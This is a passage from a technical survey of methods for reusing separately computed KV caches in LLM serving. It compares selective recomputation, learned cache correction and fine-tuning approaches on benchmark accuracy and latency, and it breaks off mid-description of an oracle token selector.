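A server can correct positions and remove repeated sinks without letting any document attend to another. Selective recomputation, by contrast, lets the recomputed tokens attend to earlier documents. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can also test whether the missing attention reduced quality. If quality recovers, the missing attention was probably part of the problem.

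The experiment has known endpoints. Recomputing no tokens leaves the joined cache, and recomputing all of them should give full prefill. Wang, Yin and colleagues checked the second endpoint for two recomputation systems, and both generated exactly the same tokens as full prefill. For anything in between, the share of the loss that a repair recovers is

$$R=\frac{S_{\text{repaired}}-S_{\text{joined}}}{S_{\text{full}}-S_{\text{joined}}}$$

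$R$ can underestimate the effect of the missing attention between documents, because most tokens still lack that attention. It can also overestimate the effect, because recomputing a document's first tokens weakens its attention sink as well.

### How CacheBlend picks its tokens

At each layer of the model, CacheBlend, the 2024 system by Yao and colleagues, computes queries, keys and values for the selected tokens only. It writes the new keys and values over the stored ones, lets each selected token attend to the mix of new and stored entries up to and including its own position, and passes the outputs to the next layer. A token dropped at one layer has no output to pass on, so the system can't select it again at a later layer.

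In the example of Ada and the Po, recomputing only *Turin* in Document 2 would let that token attend to Document 1, so its entry could encode that Ada lives there. The entry for *Po* would not change, but a query about Ada could now match a token in the same sentence as the answer. Recomputing a few well-chosen tokens might therefore give much of the benefit of recomputing the whole document.

The obvious candidates are the tokens whose entries are furthest from full prefill. When Yao and colleagues had both caches to compare, they recomputed tokens in order of KV deviation, and the first few reduced the attention deviation most. A server doesn't have the full-prefill cache, so CacheBlend estimates the ranking from an early layer. It relies on the finding that neighbouring layers rank tokens similarly. Yao and colleagues explain this by the slow change of a token's vector from one layer to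 the next, since keys and values are linear functions of that vector. With an average budget of 15%, the procedure might run as follows:

1. The model processes every document token at the bottom of the stack, with attention to the earlier documents, and the system compares the results with the stored cache.
2. The system keeps slightly more tokens than the budget, say the 18% with the largest deviation.
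3. At the next layer, the model recomputes only those tokens. The system compares them with the cache again and keeps a slightly smaller share.
4. The narrowing continues upwards, perhaps to 12%, so that the average comes out at 15%.

The paper places the first comparison at the "first layer", but it can't be comparing that layer's keys and values, which are already exact once the positions are corrected. The comparison must use something that depends on other tokens, either the output of the first layer's attention, as one passage of the paper suggests, or the keys and values of the second layer. In both cases, the first ranking reflects only what the first layer's attention would have brought in from earlier documents.

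This limits what CacheBlend can detect. The first layer works on words that have not yet absorbed any context, so it can link two mentions of *Turin* but has little basis for linking two descriptions of the same person. By the time a higher layer could make that link, CacheBlend has dropped most tokens. Similar rankings in neighbouring layers don't remove the problem, because similarity can fade over many layers. If each layer's ranking had a correlation of 0.9 with the previous one, and the changes were unrelated to each other, the correlation after 30 layers would be about $0.9^{30}=0.04$. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that one layer may not reliably predict the deeper ones, so they narrow the set gradually, but narrowing can't bring back a token that the first comparison missed. In *SpecCache*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues found that KV deviations are more pronounced in deep layers. They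 use the deep layers of a small second model, because computing those of the main model would take too much computation.

### Why 15% might be enough

Attention is sparse, meaning that most tokens give substantial weight to only a few others. Yao and colleagues argue that only a few document tokens should therefore attend strongly to earlier documents, and that only those tokens' cache entries should change much.

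A later measurement suggests this argument is too simple. Peng and colleagues found that, in the first layer, tokens in the last of about 30 documents direct an average of a third to three fifths of their attention to earlier documents. Many cache entries should therefore change, so a small budget can succeed only if most of the remaining error doesn't affect the answer.

In the original tests, nearly all the loss from joining separately computed caches seemed to come from the documents not attending to one another. Yao and colleagues gave Mistral-7B, Yi-34B and Llama-70B six 512-token passages per question. According to the paper's introduction, CacheBlend, which recomputes some tokens so that they attend to the earlier documents, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher in F1 on question answering than plain joining. (The evaluation section gives 0.15 to 0.35, but for F1 and a summarization measure together.)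 With Yi-34B, recomputing 5% to 18% of the tokens brought the scores to within 0.002 of full prefill.

### Choosing tokens by the question's attention

A token can change a lot when it attends to the earlier documents and still be irrelevant to the question. Such tokens can use up the budget, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call a "crowding-out effect" in *ProphetKV*. In their example, the question is which city Alice stays in on Monday. The answer requires the first and third of three texts, and the second contains misleading details. CacheBlend and two other methods used most of a 20% budget on irrelevant tokens, and the model wrongly answered "Paris".

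ProphetKV chooses tokens by how much attention the question gives them. The justification starts from what token $t$ contributes to a head's output. Let $\Phi_t$ be the question's average attention to the token and $V_t$ its value under full prefill, and let $\Phi'_t$ and $V'_t$ be the same quantities with a joined cache. With $\Delta\Phi_t=\Phi_t-\Phi'_t$ and $\Delta V_t=V_t-V'_t$, the error in the token's contribution is

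$$\left\lVert\Phi_tV_t-\Phi'_tV'_t\right\rVert=\left\lVert\Delta\Phi_t\,V'_t+\Phi_t\,\Delta V_t\right\rVert$$

An ideal selector would recompute the tokens with the largest error, but finding them requires the full-prefill cache. Wang, Chen and colleagues therefore tried ranking tokens by single quantities. Ranking by the change in attention, $|\Delta\Phi_t|$, left the least error. Ranking by the attention in the joined cache, $\Phi'_t$, or by the change in the value, $\lVert\Delta V_t\rVert$, was nearly as good, but ranking by the length of the value did poorly. Of the three good rankings, only $\Phi'_t$ is available before recomputation. ProphetKV computes it by running the question once over the joined cache and averaging the attention over question tokens and layers. A second pass then recomputes the highest-scoring tokens.

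The close result for $\lVert\Delta V_t\rVert$ suggests that deviation isn't a bad criterion in itself. CacheBlend is at a disadvantage because it has to estimate the deviation in 30 or more layers from an early one, whereas a single pass over the question takes little compute and measures $\Phi'_t$ in every layer.

$\Phi'_t$ is also imperfect, because a joined cache misdirects the question's attention, often towards the last document. A budget of 20% tolerates some of this error, since the relevant tokens need only rank in the top fifth and the model attends to them again after the repair. With that budget, Wang, Chen and colleagues report 96% to 101% of full-prefill accuracy.

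The fusion method of Wang, Xie and colleagues applies the same idea using only the final layer's attention, with a question that the model has processed without the documents. Yan and colleagues argue that this approach can miss evidence for questions that need several facts. Their system, QCFuse, selects a few representative tokens in each document beforehand. The question attends to these tokens, and QCFuse then uses the question's attention in a few middle layers to score all the document tokens.

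RelaxKV, by Qi and colleagues, chooses tokens separately at every layer, because the tokens that the question attends to change with depth. To recompute a token at layer 20, the model must also recompute it in every layer below, so the real budget is larger than the nominal one. In one test with Qwen3-14B, a nominal 15% meant recomputing 43% of all token-layer pairs. To compensate, RelaxKV lets the recomputed tokens attend only to tokens selected in at least one layer, which made up 63% of the context in that test.

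The restriction also tests how much of the missing attention matters. Qi and colleagues kept ProphetKV's choice of tokens and changed only what those tokens could attend to. The average score on seven LongBench tasks fell from 53.1 to 52.7 for Qwen3-14B and rose from 57.2 to 57.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. Apparently, the repaired tokens needed to attend only to the parts of the earlier documents that were relevant to the question.

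### How much each repair recovers

Qi and colleagues compared the methods on the same models, prompts and 512-token pieces, with correct positions throughout. All the repairs below had a nominal budget of 20%. The first two columns of numbers give average LongBench scores, and the others give $R$:

| Model | Joined cache | Full prefill | CacheBlend | EPIC | ProphetKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 52.8 | 69% | 73% | 101% |
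| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.4 | 55.7 | 44% | 66% | 105% |
| Phi-4-14B | 23.9 | 47.7 | 36% | 51% | 91% |

On a fourth model, Llama-3.2-3B, CacheBlend recovered 3% of the loss and EPIC recovered 48%. On all four models, EPIC's fixed rule of recomputing the beginning of each document did better than CacheBlend's method of selecting tokens by their deviation in early layers.

ProphetKV recovered 91% or more, but values above 100% suggest that $R$ shouldn't be taken at face value. In full prefill, a question that comes after the documents can't affect their tokens. A repair guided by the question refreshes the tokens that already get the most attention from the question and leaves the rest in their old state, which may make the refreshed tokens easier for the model to find. With 32,000 tokens of context from LV-Eval, a benchmark with natural distractors, RelaxKV scored 25.4 against 23.3 for full prefill.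 Qi and colleagues suggest that limiting attention to relevant text filters out noise. Part of the recovery may therefore come from help that full prefill doesn't provide.

### Early optimism and later failures

In 2026, Pan and colleagues tested repairs on unmodified Qwen3-4B and Gemma4-12B and found much larger gaps than the 2024 paper had. Recomputing 20% of the document tokens raised Qwen3-4B's score on 2WikiMultihopQA from 2.5 to 59.5 with ProphetKV and to 64.5 with CacheBlend, against 80.0 for full prefill. The two methods recovered 74% and 80% of the loss, leaving the model 20.5 and 15.5 points short. On Gemma4-12B, recomputing the same share with ProphetKV raised scores by only 3 to 12 points on questions that combine several passages. Most of that model's layers attend only to the last 1,024 tokens, so Pan and colleagues could score tokens using only its eight full-attention layers.

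CacheBlend did much worse on multi-value retrieval, where the model must list every value a long text gives for one key. With a 20% budget, it scored 26.6 on Qwen3-4B and 17.9 on Gemma4-12B, compared with 88.6 and 93.5 for full prefill.

The length of the context explains part of the contrast. Qi and colleagues ran the same kind of task on Qwen3-14B at four lengths, which correspond to about 8, 16, 32 and 64 pieces:

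| Method | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined cache | 52.0 | 41.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| CacheBlend | 69.3 | 55.5 | 41.5 | 20.3 |
| EPIC | 57.2 | 49.0 | 52.2 | 71.3 |
| ProphetKV | 96.7 | 98.8 | 92.8 | 91.2 |
| Full prefill | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.7 | 95.8 |

CacheBlend recovers 36% of the loss with 8 pieces, but only 5% with 32 and 8% with 64. The 2024 tests used six pieces. A joined cache loses less with so few pieces, so there is less to repair. Yao and colleagues varied the number and length of their passages on 2WikiMultihopQA, and CacheBlend saved about the same proportion of computation at near-constant quality. However, the limits of their models kept those prompts short.

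The task also matters, because CacheBlend chooses tokens without knowing the question. In a 24,000-token retrieval prompt, the sentences containing the wanted values may make up less than 1% of the text, and their early deviation doesn't mark them as important. In ordinary question answering, the relevant names often occur in several documents, so first-layer attention is more likely to connect them. This difference would explain why, in Pan and colleagues' tests, CacheBlend beat ProphetKV on 2WikiMultihopQA but failed on retrieval. The advantage isn't stable, since ProphetKV did better on the same dataset when Qi and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B.

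ProphetKV's retrieval results also complicate the idea that repair works by letting documents read one another. The pieces of text in this task don't depend on each other, so recomputation can hardly have supplied missing facts. Yet recomputing a fifth of the tokens raised the score at 8,000 tokens from 41 to 99. It probably made the right tokens easier to find, either by changing their keys or by reducing attention to other tokens.

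### Correcting every token

CacheRepair, by Wang, Yin and colleagues, uses a small separate network to predict a correction for every token, rather than recomputing a few tokens with the language model. The network compresses each token's stored keys and values from every layer into one vector and combines this with the token's identity. It does not take the question as input. Five to seven attention blocks then pass information within each document and from earlier documents to later ones. The network outputs the predicted difference between the joined and full-prefill caches, and the system adds it to the joined cache. Wang, Yin and colleagues trained one network per language model on 50,000 examples of retrieved passages.

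With at most 4,096 document tokens per prompt, the largest versions recovered 69% to 77% of the lost F1 on MuSiQue and 72% to 94% on HotpotQA, across Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Because the correction doesn't depend on the question, the recovery can't come from highlighting tokens relevant to the question. Compared with ProphetKV's scores, this is better evidence that differences in the document caches themselves cause much of the loss.

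The corrected cache was still far from exact. For Qwen2.5-3B, a medium-sized network halved the relative error of the keys, but it reduced the error of the values by only 24% at the start of documents and 16% elsewhere. To see which correction mattered, Wang, Yin and colleagues applied the two parts separately on 256 MuSiQue questions:

| Correction | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5 |
| Keys only | 18.8 |
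| Values only | 0.0 |
| Keys and values | 26.6 |
| Full prefill | 33.1 |

With only the values corrected, every answer ran to the length limit. The network had learned to predict the key and value parts together, so this doesn't mean that accurate values are harmful in general. But Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they combined full-prefill values with separately computed keys. The fit between keys and values seems to matter at least as much as the accuracy of either.

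### Separating restored reading from removed sinks

All of these repairs may also weaken the repeated sinks. EPIC does so by design. CacheBlend probably often selects the first tokens of documents, where errors are largest. Methods guided by the question's attention are likely to select them too, because sinks attract so much attention. Yan and colleagues warn that sinks can bias the final-layer signal. The recovery therefore combines the effect of weakening sinks with the effect of letting documents read one another.

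EPIC's results at different lengths suggest that sinks account for more of the loss as the number of documents grows. On multi-value retrieval, it recovered 11% of the loss with 8 pieces and 70% with 64, as one would expect if dozens of sinks were diluting the question's attention. But its score was also higher at 32,000 tokens than at 4,000, and neither sinks nor missing attention can explain why a longer prompt would be easier. A 20% budget also lets EPIC recompute about the first 100 tokens of each piece, enough for those tokens to take in some content from earlier pieces.

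The sink effect might account for less of CacheBlend's 2024 gains of 0.1 to 0.2. In the plain-joining baseline, Yao and colleagues encoded each document after a stretch of dummy text to get the positions right. If they left the entries for that text out of the joined cache, they left out the sinks too, and the gains would have to come from something else.

The closest thing to a direct test is a variant of CacheRepair whose attention never crosses from one document to another. It can correct a document only in ways that don't depend on what the other documents contain. Wang, Yin and colleagues trained it for as long as a normal version and measured the relative errors:

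| Part of the cache | Joined cache | Without exchange | With exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys, start of later documents | 0.310 | 0.191 | 0.148 |
| Keys, rest of later documents | 0.182 | 0.126 | 0.095 |
| Values, start of later documents | 0.604 | 0.503 | 0.469 |
| Values, rest of later documents | 0.339 | 0.310 | 0.290 |
| Keys, first document | 0.007 | 0.115 | 0.011 |

In later documents, the variant without exchange achieved 59% to 75% of the normal version's error reduction. Much of the difference that the network can predict is therefore roughly what any preceding text would have caused, including the loss of sink behaviour at the start. Predicting the rest requires knowing what the other documents contain.

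This doesn't make the generic part more important for answers. F1 on MuSiQue was 0.246 with exchange and 0.013 without it, compared with 0.146 for the uncorrected cache. The variant without exchange reduced most of the errors, but the last row of the table shows that it corrupted the first document, which had needed no correction and also contains the opening of the whole prompt. Wang, Yin and colleagues consider this a plausible cause of the low score but haven't isolated it. Restoring the first document's original entries would be a simple check.

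The video experiments with Kamera are evidence against a generic effect, because replacing an earlier segment with neutral filler removed none of the difference in the cache. However, a single filler may not represent typical text well, whereas a trained network learns the average effect of many documents.

For questions about several articles, subtracting one set of results from another gives a rough estimate of how much of the loss comes from entries that lack the earlier documents, apart from the sinks. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, discarded dummy tokens recovered about 20% of the loss that remained with correct positions, and recomputing two tokens per document recovered 32%. In the tests by Pan and colleagues, recomputing a fifth of all tokens recovered 74% to 80% for Qwen3-4B. If these figures were comparable, the difference would be about 40% to 60% of the loss. But they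 come from different models and datasets, so the estimate could easily be far off. It also includes generic changes along with specific ones, so the share due to missing content is probably smaller.

A cleaner experiment would vary the two factors independently. It would discard dummy tokens to remove the sinks, then recompute the same later tokens twice, once with attention to the real earlier documents and once with attention to unrelated text of the same length. The difference between the two scores would measure how much attention to the other documents' content helps.

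### What repair costs

Selective recomputation loses some of the time saved by joining caches. Yao and colleagues hide much of this delay by recomputing one layer while the next layer's cache loads. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with 4,000 tokens, recomputing 15% of them takes 3 milliseconds per layer, while loading a layer from a fast disk takes 16 milliseconds. For the 70-billion-parameter model, recomputing takes 7 milliseconds and loading takes 4, so some of the delay remains. In their tests, the first token arrived 2.2 to 3.3 times sooner than with full prefill.

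The time spent selecting tokens by the question's attention is harder to hide, because ProphetKV needs the documents' keys from every layer before it can start recomputing. It also needs the individual attention weights, which fast attention programs normally don't store. Pan and colleagues timed the steps for Qwen3-4B with 16,000 tokens. Processing the question over the joined cache took 25 milliseconds, selecting tokens added 43, and recomputing 5% of them added 46. The two added steps reduced the speedup over full prefill from 14 times to 3.1 times.

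The quality results above mostly used budgets of 20%, which take longer. Going from 5% to 10% made recomputation 1.7 times slower, which would reduce the speedup to about 2.4. At matched quality, Yan and colleagues found QCFuse 1.7 times faster than full prefill and 1.5 times faster than ProphetKV on average, which implies that ProphetKV was only slightly faster than full prefill.

The share of recomputed tokens is a poor guide to the time saved. When Wang, Yin and colleagues ran CacheBlend on Llama-3.1-8B with 16,000 tokens and a 10% recomputation budget, it used 13% of the arithmetic of full prefill but took 73% of the time. Recomputing scattered tokens also wastes memory. Servers store caches in blocks, and Pan and colleagues report that even at a 5% budget, ProphetKV changes entries in 61% to 91% of the blocks. Requests that use the same documents then need their own copies of most of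 the cache.

CacheRepair avoids rerunning the language model on the documents. In the same test with Llama-3.1-8B, it took 307 milliseconds, compared with 172 for the unrepaired cache and 1,373 for full prefill. However, it requires training a separate network beforehand for every language model. Wang, Yin and colleagues calculate that a server would have to answer between 2.0 and 5.8 million requests before the time saved equalled the time spent on training.

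## How far can training recover the loss?

Training adapts the model to the separately computed caches, instead of correcting the caches through recomputation. Most trained methods add no time to a request. Their results also help show how much the missing attention between documents matters, because the trained model usually still uses caches computed without it.

### Fine-tuning with a different mask

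Ma and colleagues used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict given answers word by word, but changed the attention mask so that documents could not attend to one another. Training updated all the model's weights, so the model could learn both to encode documents and to read them differently. They also trained on each sample with the normal mask to preserve the model's ability to use full prefill.

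The training set combined general instructions with 20,000 questions from TriviaQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, each with ten retrieved passages. A larger Llama model wrote the answers from those passages. The datasets' own answers were sometimes missing from the passages, so training on them could have taught the model to ignore its documents.

Adaptation took roughly 500 to 1,000 steps of 64 samples. The table gives accuracy in percent:

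| Model | Reads documents with | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Full prefill | 62.0 | 68.4 | 58.6 | 75.7 | 66.1 |
| Same data, normal mask | Full prefill | 73.2 | 74.8 | 61.5 | 75.8 | 71.3 |
| Same data, normal mask | Joined cache | 42.9 | 42.1 | 48.3 | 66.5 | 49.9 |
| Same data, both masks | Joined cache | 72.2 | 72.3 | 60.4 | 75.1 | 70.0 |
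| Same data, both masks | Full prefill | 73.6 | 75.2 | 62.2 | 76.2 | 71.8 |

Training recovered about 94% of the loss, raising the average score from 49.9% to 70.0%. This is 1.3 points below the 71.3% averaged by a model trained on the same data under the normal mask. Ma and colleagues describe the recovery as full because the starting model scored 66.1%, but that comparison is less fair because the starting model had not trained on retrieved passages.

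The gap was 1.0 and 0.7 points on the two benchmarks that also supplied training questions. On the two the model had not trained on, it was 2.5 points for HotpotQA and 1.1 for Natural Questions. The paper's statement that the gap is at most 1% therefore doesn't hold for HotpotQA. With full prefill, the model that also trained with the extra mask scored slightly higher than the one trained only with the normal mask.

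Tachibana and colleagues repeated the procedure with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and recovered less of the loss. On the same four benchmarks, training raised the average with joined caches from 47.3% to 67.6%, which is 75% of the way to the 74.4% that full prefill reached after normal training on the same data. The largest gap, 10.7 points, was on 2WikiMultihopQA, even though the training data included questions from that dataset. They used a tenth of the original learning rate, so the model may not have finished adapting.

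### Better answers from a single document

Training can raise scores for reasons unrelated to joining caches. TurboRAG, by Lu and colleagues, fine-tunes the whole model in nearly the same way as Block-Attention. In *CoinRAG*, Kim, Park and Yang (2026) applied this fine-tuning to Qwen2-7B and compared the result with the original model using full prefill. Over three datasets, each at its best number of 512-token chunks, TurboRAG averaged an F1 score of 40.6, compared with 40.3 for full prefill.

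The trained model's scores aren't evidence of a full recovery, because training also made the model much better at the task itself. With one chunk, there are no other documents to attend to, yet the trained model scored 49.1 on HotpotQA and the original model only 40.1. Going from one chunk to 20 raised the trained model's score by only 0.6 points, while going from one to ten raised the original model's by 8.3.

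On MuSiQue, TurboRAG's trained model scored highest with a single chunk, at 27.4, although the questions require facts from several passages. The original model improved from 21.0 with one chunk to 26.5 with ten. TurboRAG gained from extra chunks on 2WikiMultihopQA but little elsewhere, which its overall tie with full prefill doesn't show. A full-prefill model with the same training would probably have scored higher than both models.

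### Learning from the model's own full prefill

Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, avoids much of this problem. Here the teacher is the original model with full prefill and the student is a copy that reads separately encoded documents, so the student mostly learns to reproduce what the model could already do.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation*, developed such a method after testing the released Block-Attention model on LongBench. That model scored 12.2 on LongBench's synthetic tasks, while its starting model scored 65.7 with full prefill. Further fine-tuning on the researchers' own data raised the Block-Attention model's score only to 15.1. In one of these tasks, the model must say which numbered paragraph an abstract summarises. The number is at the start of each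 paragraph, where separate encoding distorts keys and values most.

Their method, block distillation, makes three changes:

- Four copies of a new token precede every document and serve as its attention sink.
- The model encodes a random subset of documents separately, while the rest attend to everything before them. The student has to match the teacher's predictions throughout the rest, so it practises reading joined caches on document text as well as on answers.
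- Answer tokens that suffer most from separate encoding count for more in training.

The weight of an answer token is

$$w=\alpha\,\max(L_{\text{sep}}-L_{\text{full}},\,0)+\beta$$

where $L_{\text{sep}}$ and $L_{\text{full}}$ are the teacher's prediction losses on that token with separate encoding and with full prefill. For Qwen models, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.1. A token with losses of 3 and 1 gets a weight of 0.5, while one that is equally easy both ways gets 0.1.

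Results on LongBench were close to full prefill for all four models:

| Model | Questions on several documents: original, full prefill | Distilled, full prefill | Distilled, joined cache | Synthetic tasks: original, full prefill | Distilled, full prefill | Distilled, joined cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36.9 | 38.7 | 37.6 | 66.3 | 67.7 | 66.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.8 | 42.0 | 41.9 | 65.9 | 66.5 | 66.9 |
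| Qwen3-8B | 40.5 | 42.8 | 41.8 | 67.0 | 67.3 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 46.3 | 47.2 | 46.3 | 69.2 | 70.1 | 69.2 |

The distilled models with full prefill are the better baseline because they had the same training. Joined caches scored at most 1.3 points below them in these two categories. The loss was between 0.3 and 2.0 points on multi-hop questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations.

Removing the sink tokens from Qwen3-4B's training lowered its synthetic score from 66.3 to 52.3, and giving every answer token the same weight lowered it to 45.5. But equal weights raised the score for questions on several documents from 37.6 to 42.9, so unequal weighting helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

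These results may not carry over directly to retrieved passages. A separate trained model chose where to cut the LongBench texts, and the choice of cuts can strongly affect scores. The Block-Attention model scored 10.8 on questions about several documents when the texts were cut at the ends of sentences, compared with 30 to 37 when they were cut in other ways into the same number of pieces.

### Wrapping and linking the documents

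KV Packet trains only the vectors that wrap each document, and Chen and colleagues use the same 16 vectors for every document. For Llama-3.1-8B, this means training about 65,000 parameters while the model's own 8 billion stay fixed. The model first answers a question with full prefill. Training then adjusts the vectors so that the model makes the same predictions from the wrapped, separately encoded documents, and a few hundred examples were enough to do this.

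Training on the teacher's full distribution over possible next words helped on difficult questions. On MuSiQue, Llama-3.1-8B reached an F1 of 0.375 this way, compared with 0.226 when trained only on the words the teacher generated.

KVLink places trainable tokens between documents and fine-tunes the model along with them. These link tokens can attend to earlier documents, so a server has to compute them for each request. They restore a little of the missing attention, much as EPIC does by recomputing the first tokens of each document.

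This link did not give KVLink a clear advantage. Chen and colleagues compared KVLink with KV Packet on 3-billion-parameter Llama models. The KVLink model kept 44% of its own full-prefill F1 on HotpotQA and 26% on MuSiQue, while the KV Packet model kept 78% and 48% of its own. The comparison probably favours KV Packet, because Chen and colleagues generally train its vectors on the datasets they test but used a released KVLink model. When Kim and colleagues retrained KVLink and TurboRAG, KVLink's best score was 2.8 points higher than TurboRAG's on HotpotQA but 5.8 points lower on 2WikiMultihopQA.

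### Training only the encoding or only the reading

*SemPIC* trains only how the model encodes documents. It uses LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model and keeps the model's own weights fixed. The added matrices are active while the model processes a document, but not while it processes the question and generates the answer. As in KV Packet, the training target is the model's own output with full prefill.

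The results are F1 scores on 100 test examples per model and task, with separate training for each. The last row averages all 12 combinations of model and task, including simple retrieval from biographies and long texts:

| Model and task | Joined cache | KV Packet | SemPIC | Both | Full prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MuSiQue | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
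| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B, MuSiQue | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

SemPIC encodes one document at a time, so its caches can't contain anything from the other documents in a prompt. The model also uses its original weights to process the question and read those caches. Yet the average score rises from 0.17 to 0.60, almost the full-prefill level. Most of the loss on these tasks therefore came from how the model stored each document, not from missing information about the other documents. MuSiQue is the exception, where SemPIC still scores 0.10 to 0.11 below full prefill.

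Chen and colleagues came to a similar conclusion with 2,000 HotpotQA questions. The average F1 was 0.215 with a plain joined cache, 0.423 with wrapped documents, 0.443 when the wrapped documents could also attend to one another, and 0.460 with full prefill. The wrappers recovered 85% of the F1 lost by joining caches, and attention between documents recovered only another 8%.

That 8% may be an underestimate, because the vectors were trained without attention between documents and may have worked less well with it. The experiment also doesn't prove that the missing attention caused only a small part of the original loss, because training may have taught the model to get the same information in another way.

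The opposite approach is to leave the caches alone and train only how the question reads them, as *ATTUNER* does for AI agents that reuse text. Pan and colleagues built their own versions of both approaches for Qwen3-4B and tested them on 2WikiMultihopQA:

| What they trained | Score | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 0% |
| Reading by the question | 13.5 | 14% |
| Encoding of documents | 61.5 | 76% |
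| Whole model | 71.8 | 89% |
| Full prefill, original model | 80.0 | 100% |

The mismatch seems to lie mainly in the encoding. A simple argument shows why the failure of reading alone is informative. Suppose every cached key $k$ needed the same linear correction $M$. Ignoring position rotations, the model could leave the keys alone and change the query $q$, because

$$q^{\top}(Mk)=(M^{\top}q)^{\top}k$$

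A model trained only in how it reads the caches could learn this. Its low score suggests the needed correction varies from token to token, or builds up over the layers during encoding. But this result comes from one model and one dataset, and *ATTUNER* itself might do better than the imitation.

Successful training does not make the model's attention resemble its attention under full prefill. With SemPIC, the first token of each document still received 130 to 3,200 times as much attention as a typical token inside it. Within documents, the difference between the question's attention and its attention under full prefill was still 56% to 99% as large as with an untrained joined cache. The model apparently learned to reach similar answers even though each document still had its own attention sink.

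Some of what SemPIC learned was specific to the training task. Training on biographies raised Qwen3-8B's HotpotQA score only from 0.13 to 0.16. Training on HotpotQA transferred much better and gave 0.38 on MuSiQue, above the 0.34 from training on MuSiQue itself. Training on a mixture of all the tasks gave an average score of 0.57, almost as high as training on each task separately.

### What remains lost

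In November 2026, Pan and colleagues reported that even training the whole model left large gaps. They had each model answer prompts with full prefill, then fine-tuned it to give the same answers from separately encoded documents. On multi-value retrieval, Qwen3-4B still scored 36.9 points below full prefill and Gemma4-12B 10.7 points below. On multi-hop questions, Gemma4-12B lost 2.6% to 6.1% of its full-prefill score. Qwen3-4B lost up to 13.8%, falling from 42.6 to 36.7 on MuSiQue.

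The model that Tachibana and colleagues trained also did poorly on multi-value retrieval. With 4,000 tokens, it scored 99.9 when it had to find a single value but 53.1 when it had to find several, compared with 100 for full prefill. The values don't depend on one another, so difficulty combining facts can't explain all of the remaining loss. Models may have trouble attending to several separately encoded places at once.

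The remaining loss also grows with the number of documents. The trained model averaged 82.7 on RULER's tasks with 4,000 tokens, compared with 94.8 for full prefill. With 124,000 tokens, it averaged 6.2, compared with 80.2 for full prefill. The longest test prompts had more than 200 pieces, far more than the ten documents in each retrieval sample used for training.

KV Packet degrades more gently. Chen and colleagues trained its vectors on prompts with four documents and tested them on up to 16. In a retrieval task, it recovered 71% of the loss with four documents, 74% with eight and 60% with 16. In another test, they joined up to four MuSiQue passages into each separately encoded document. This raised F1 from 0.133 to 0.208, close to the 0.235 of full prefill. However, a server can then reuse a cache only when the same group of passages recurs.

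Standard measures can miss a loss of quality in long answers. On summaries of several news articles, KV Packet and full prefill had almost the same word overlap with reference summaries. But when a language model compared the summaries in pairs, it rated full prefill better in 66.5% of its judgments and KV Packet better in 31.5%.

### Combining training with recomputation

Since training leaves the documents unable to attend to one another, recomputing some tokens might close the remaining gap. Tachibana and colleagues argued for this combination in September 2026. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with the Block-Attention method, then used CacheBlend to recompute 15% of the tokens:

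| Test | Joined cache | Training only | Recomputation only | Both | Full prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four question-answering benchmarks | 47.3 | 67.6 | 65.7 | 69.2 | 74.4 |
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | 71.6 | 82.7 | 84.0 | 86.5 | 94.8 |
| RULER, 124,000 tokens | 1.9 | 6.2 | 47.0 | 56.7 | 80.2 |

Combining training with CacheBlend did best in all three tests, but it still fell far short of full prefill on the longest prompts. Tachibana and colleagues attribute its advantage to the methods' different effects on errors in the keys. Training reduced the typical error, while CacheBlend removed many of the largest ones.

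The combination reportedly cut the time to the first token by 80% compared with full prefill at 124,000 tokens, when both used the same attention program. When full prefill used a faster program that works only for ordinary attention, it took about as long as the combination.

Pan and colleagues found much less benefit from adding a fixed selection rule to a trained model. With a 5% budget, ProphetKV raised multi-value retrieval scores by an average of 19.9 points across three models but lowered 2WikiMultihopQA scores by 2.9 points. The drop for Qwen3-4B was 5.5 points. Even with a 10% budget, CacheBlend changed multi-value retrieval scores by −4.0 to +3.2 points and had little effect on multi-hop questions.

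Recomputation can make a trained model's answers worse, even though it gives tokens access to more context. The model has learned to read documents encoded alone, and recomputation mixes in cache entries of a different kind. Tachibana and colleagues trained with both masks, so their model had also learned to read documents that attend to one another. This might explain why CacheBlend helped it more consistently, but nobody has tested that. Their model also had more of the loss left to recover.

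### Learning which tokens to recompute

Pan and colleagues tested whether recomputation itself was the problem by replacing the fixed rules with two oracles, which are selectors that use information a real server wouldn't have. Each oracle selected 5% of the tokens to recompute in the trained models.

One oracle ranks tokens by how much attention they receive from the question in full prefill. ProphetKV ranks them the same way but measures attention in the joined cache, so any difference between the two arises because the joined cache shifts the question's attention to the wrong tokens.

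The other oracle estimates how much recomputing a token would help the model produce the answer $y$ that it gives with full prefill. For token $t$, it calculates

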